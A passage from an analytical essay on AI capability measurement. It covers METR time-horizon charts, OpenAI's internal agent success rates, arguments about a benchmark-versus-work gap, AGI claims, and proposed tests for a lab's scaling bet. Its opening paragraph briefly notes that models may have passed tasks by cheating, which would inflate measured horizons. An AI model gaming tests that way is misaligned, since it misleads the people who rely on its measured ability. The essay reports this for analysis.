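where p is the pass rate on tasks of length t. Take b = 2/3, an invented but plausible value. A model that passes 40% of 16-hour tasks then has a horizon of about 9 hours, and one that passes 80% has a horizon of 128 hours. If the difference between 40% and 80% consists of cheating, the decision to count those attempts multiplies the horizon by about fifteen. METR did not regard its June figures as robust.

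Adding longer tasks would raise the test's ceiling, but it would not make the tasks more like a job. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real work. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended a task can be. The model doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, rarely has to save a scarce resource, and can usually make a mistake without much penalty. The absence of penalties matters most for the fifth premise of the bet, because learning from few attempts is only necessary where failure is penalized.

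MirrorCode, a test in which models rewrite existing programs from scratch, shows how long a task models can complete when the result is easy to check. The original program determines the right output for every input. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter issue, describes these as week-long programming tasks and reports that models produced at least one perfect version of 17 out of 25 programs. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each rewrote a program called gotree in several programming languages, at a cost of $100–400. If task length were the main obstacle, models that can do this should have little trouble with office work that takes an afternoon.

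### Success on real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete tasks from its own researchers without help. The first two rows below are OpenAI's figures. The last two come from fitting METR's curve to those figures, assuming that the tasks in each group have a typical length of 2.8 or 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
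|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Task length at 50% success (fitted) | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Task length at 80% success (fitted) | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Progress looks fast or slow depending on the success rate used. The task length at 50% success doubled about every five months, close to the four-month doubling time on METR's chart, while the length at 80% hardly changed. The 80% figures are much less certain because they extrapolate the curve to tasks far shorter than those used to fit it. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the fitted length at 80% would have been 28 minutes instead of 16, but the length at 50% would barely have changed.

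Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that required code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Lack of an automatic check cannot explain all of these differences, since a programmer can test inference code for speed and correct output. Agents building environments for training and evaluation succeeded only 29% of the time, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), which bears directly on the second premise of the bet. A laboratory can discard the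 failed environments, as EnvScaler and SCALECUA did, but it needs a reliable way to recognize them.

OpenAI warns that the rise since March may partly reflect changes in what researchers delegate. Researchers may have learned which jobs not to give the agents, which would raise the success rate even if the models had not improved. Or they may now delegate harder jobs, which would hide some of the improvement. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, find that the share of individual users of OpenAI's Codex who submit at least one request that would take an expert more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of the year. Those are outside users, but OpenAI's researchers probably began delegating more ambitious work too.

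The scoring method adds more uncertainty. In OpenAI's September edition of the report, an AI agent classified the outcomes, and the published rates left out sessions whose outcome was unclear. Suppose that of 100 sessions, 21 succeed, 39 fail and 40 are unclear. The published rate would be 35%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 21% to 61%. The September edition also counted successes in which a person had stepped in, and these made up more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Its rates can't be compared directly with November's, which cover work that agents did on their own.

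### A thirty-fold gap

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these reports to argue that the famous charts are wrong. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon. He finds that benchmarks imply task lengths 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

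Multiplying out these ratios gives about 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google. METR did not measure either number. Naam derives them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index. The measured value he cites is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. This ratio probably understates the gap because it compares an older model with newer ones, but it does show that about half of the 33 comes from the extrapolation.

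Part of the remaining gap may be due to the human baseline. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, a task it lists as 16 minutes might take one of METR's testers more than two and a half hours. At that extreme, the thirty-three-fold gap shrinks to about threefold. Naam replies that his gaps are larger than tenfold, which is correct but leaves a much smaller gap to attribute to benchmarks.

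Naam also raises the success rate in OpenAI's data, because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes fail. This makes the comparison with a benchmark fairer, since benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but it makes the comparison with an employee less fair, because a good employee asks what an ambiguous request means or points out that it can't be done.

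The choice of an 80% success threshold also matters. At 50%, the fitted task length on OpenAI's real tasks is 2.2 hours, about a seventh of the 16-hour minimum that METR gave for Claude Mythos Preview. The 80% threshold is better for someone who wants to stop checking the work, but 50% is enough for a researcher who runs several agents at once and can quickly discard what fails.

Even an accurate ratio of task lengths would not show that benchmarks overstate ability thirty-fold. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark scores can rank models but do not show how many times better one is than another. Task length has a true zero, unlike most benchmark scores, but ability need not be proportional to it. A thirty-three-fold gap is also only five doublings, so agents would close it in 20 months at one doubling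 every four months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because real task lengths at 80% success rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts. The fitted values above support him at 80%, but at 50% they rose nearly as fast as METR's trend.

His strongest point is that designers choose tidy tasks for benchmarks because they need to mark them mechanically. There is almost certainly some gap between benchmarks and work, and OpenAI acknowledges it. The thirty-fold figure is best read as an upper estimate for one threshold and one set of assumptions about the people in the comparison.

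Task length also seems to leave out some of the agents' value. In a survey reported in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. Such an engineer can presumably be trusted with jobs longer than 16 minutes, but the agent is available at any hour, works on many things at once and can be interrupted at any time. The respondents were judging their employer's product, which may have biased their answers.

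### What METR found in November

People have drawn opposite conclusions from two pieces of work METR published that month. The first was based on an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that AI systems may be improving themselves without human help in less than a year if the trend continues.

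The report also measures progress by benchmarks, so it cannot settle the argument with Naam. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real gain. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, but METR is confident that training compute did not cause it. The report is still compatible with OpenAI's success rates, because Anthropic's researchers mostly use their models as assistants, and an assistant that fails half its tasks can speed up research if the failures are quick to spot.

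The second piece of work, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, examines what automatic scoring leaves out. It updates the time-horizon chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, a model has to design a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers judge the result. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

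METR still found progress, rating the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design can apparently meet a minimum standard and still not be worth using. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Expert judges are slow and sometimes disagree, so such a test produces only a few rough grades, compared with thousands of exact ones from a coding benchmark.

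### Claims that general intelligence has arrived

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the start of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither executive defined AGI or named a test for it. Both also lead companies that profit when people believe AGI has arrived.

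The AGI Society compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed, and found that no generally accepted test exists. The only evidence on Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, came from earlier GPT models. Other proposals require a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, earn a degree or hold an ordinary job. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would accept success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Astra had high scores on many benchmarks, including 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. But it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, and nobody had tested it directly on several of the proposed dimensions of intelligence.

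The AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was produced by a more capable internal model, and Astra only helped to formalize and check it. Because OpenAI disclosed the proof within days of the two statements, the proof looked like further evidence for Astra.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. By that definition, the claim of AGI was premature, because in October Astra's successors still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in their maker's own laboratory. Under ARC Prize's definition, near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant evidence, but the foundation said they don't prove AGI.

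A looser definition makes the claim true but uninteresting. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, separates generality from level of ability. A pocket calculator is narrow, even though its arithmetic is superhuman. The first large language models were already general, though barely articulate. By that standard, AGI arrived years before Astra without removing any of the obstacles in this debate. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularize the term, told Musser that Astra did only things he could do himself, though it did them faster.

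### A test for each premise

A laboratory that wanted to support its bet could say in advance what it expects to observe. For each premise, one result would count in favour and another against:

| Premise | Would support it | Would count against it | Measured now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough tasks with sound checks | Experts who examine random attempts at legal briefs or research plans agree with the check, even late in training | The check's scores keep rising while the experts' ratings stop or fall | Partly: auditors have examined public coding benchmarks, but not laboratories' private tasks |
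| Machines can build the environments | A frontier model improves as much at real work after training in worlds written by its equal as in worlds built by people | The gains vanish with real software and real records | Partly: in small models, mostly on simulated tests |
| Skills transfer to untrained work | A model whose developer kept a whole occupation out of its RL training still improves greatly at that occupation | Its gains stay within the occupations it practised | Partly: in small models, between neighbouring school subjects |
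| The system adapts to unfamiliar environments | It learns private games with new rules as quickly as people do, and still learns when the screens are shuffled | It fails once familiar cues disappear, even with plenty of actions | Partly: ARC-AGI-3 covers games that suit human intuition, and no public test covers the rest |
| It can learn from few attempts | It improves as much over ten one-off cases as a new employee does | It needs hundreds of cases to match the employee's improvement after ten | Hardly: most tests allow restarts and give quick feedback |
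| It keeps what it learns, or does not need to | It works beside a new employee for six months and improves as much, without losing other skills | It stops improving after a few dozen tasks, or forgets old ones | Partly: over tens or hundreds of tasks, not months |

The third test would be the most informative, but its results would probably be the hardest to trust, because only the laboratory knows what it trained on and pretraining data contains something about every occupation. An outside evaluator would need access to the list of training environments. They would also need a second model that had practised the occupation withheld from the first, to measure how much the lack of practice lowered performance.

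A company could start the fifth test today with a hundred lawsuits, but it would have to wait a year or more for the verdicts. As a partial substitute, a model and a group of experienced lawyers could each predict the outcomes of the same pending cases, receive the results as they came in, and predict again. This would test whether the model understands what decides a case, but not whether it would have argued the case well.

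### Obstacles that were never real

A good result can mean that a laboratory removed an obstacle or that the obstacle was never there. Rerunning an old model under better conditions is one way to tell which. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, much of the model's apparent inability to learn the games turned out to be lost memory.

The same approach would work for lasting learning. Suppose a model with fixed weights and a file of notes works in the building company's accounts department for six months, and by the end it can identify customers who are about to go bankrupt as accurately as the employee can. That would show that the job doesn't require continual changes to the weights and that such judgement can be written down. If the model reached the employee's level only after someone invented a new way of updating its weights, the lack of such a method would have been a real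 obstacle.

Good first attempts would be evidence of progress on one-off work. If a model trained only in replayable domains predicted the outcomes of its first hundred lawsuits as well as experienced lawyers did, the necessary knowledge must have been available outside those lawsuits. Patel's argument that models need much greater sample efficiency would then fail for predicting outcomes, even if sample efficiency had not improved.

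Companies' use of models would be a cruder kind of evidence. If companies gave most of their jobs to models that still learned slowly and retained nothing from one day to the next, and the models did the work at least as well as people had, then neither weakness would have been an obstacle to AGI as the charter defines it. Both would still be obstacles under ARC Prize's definition.
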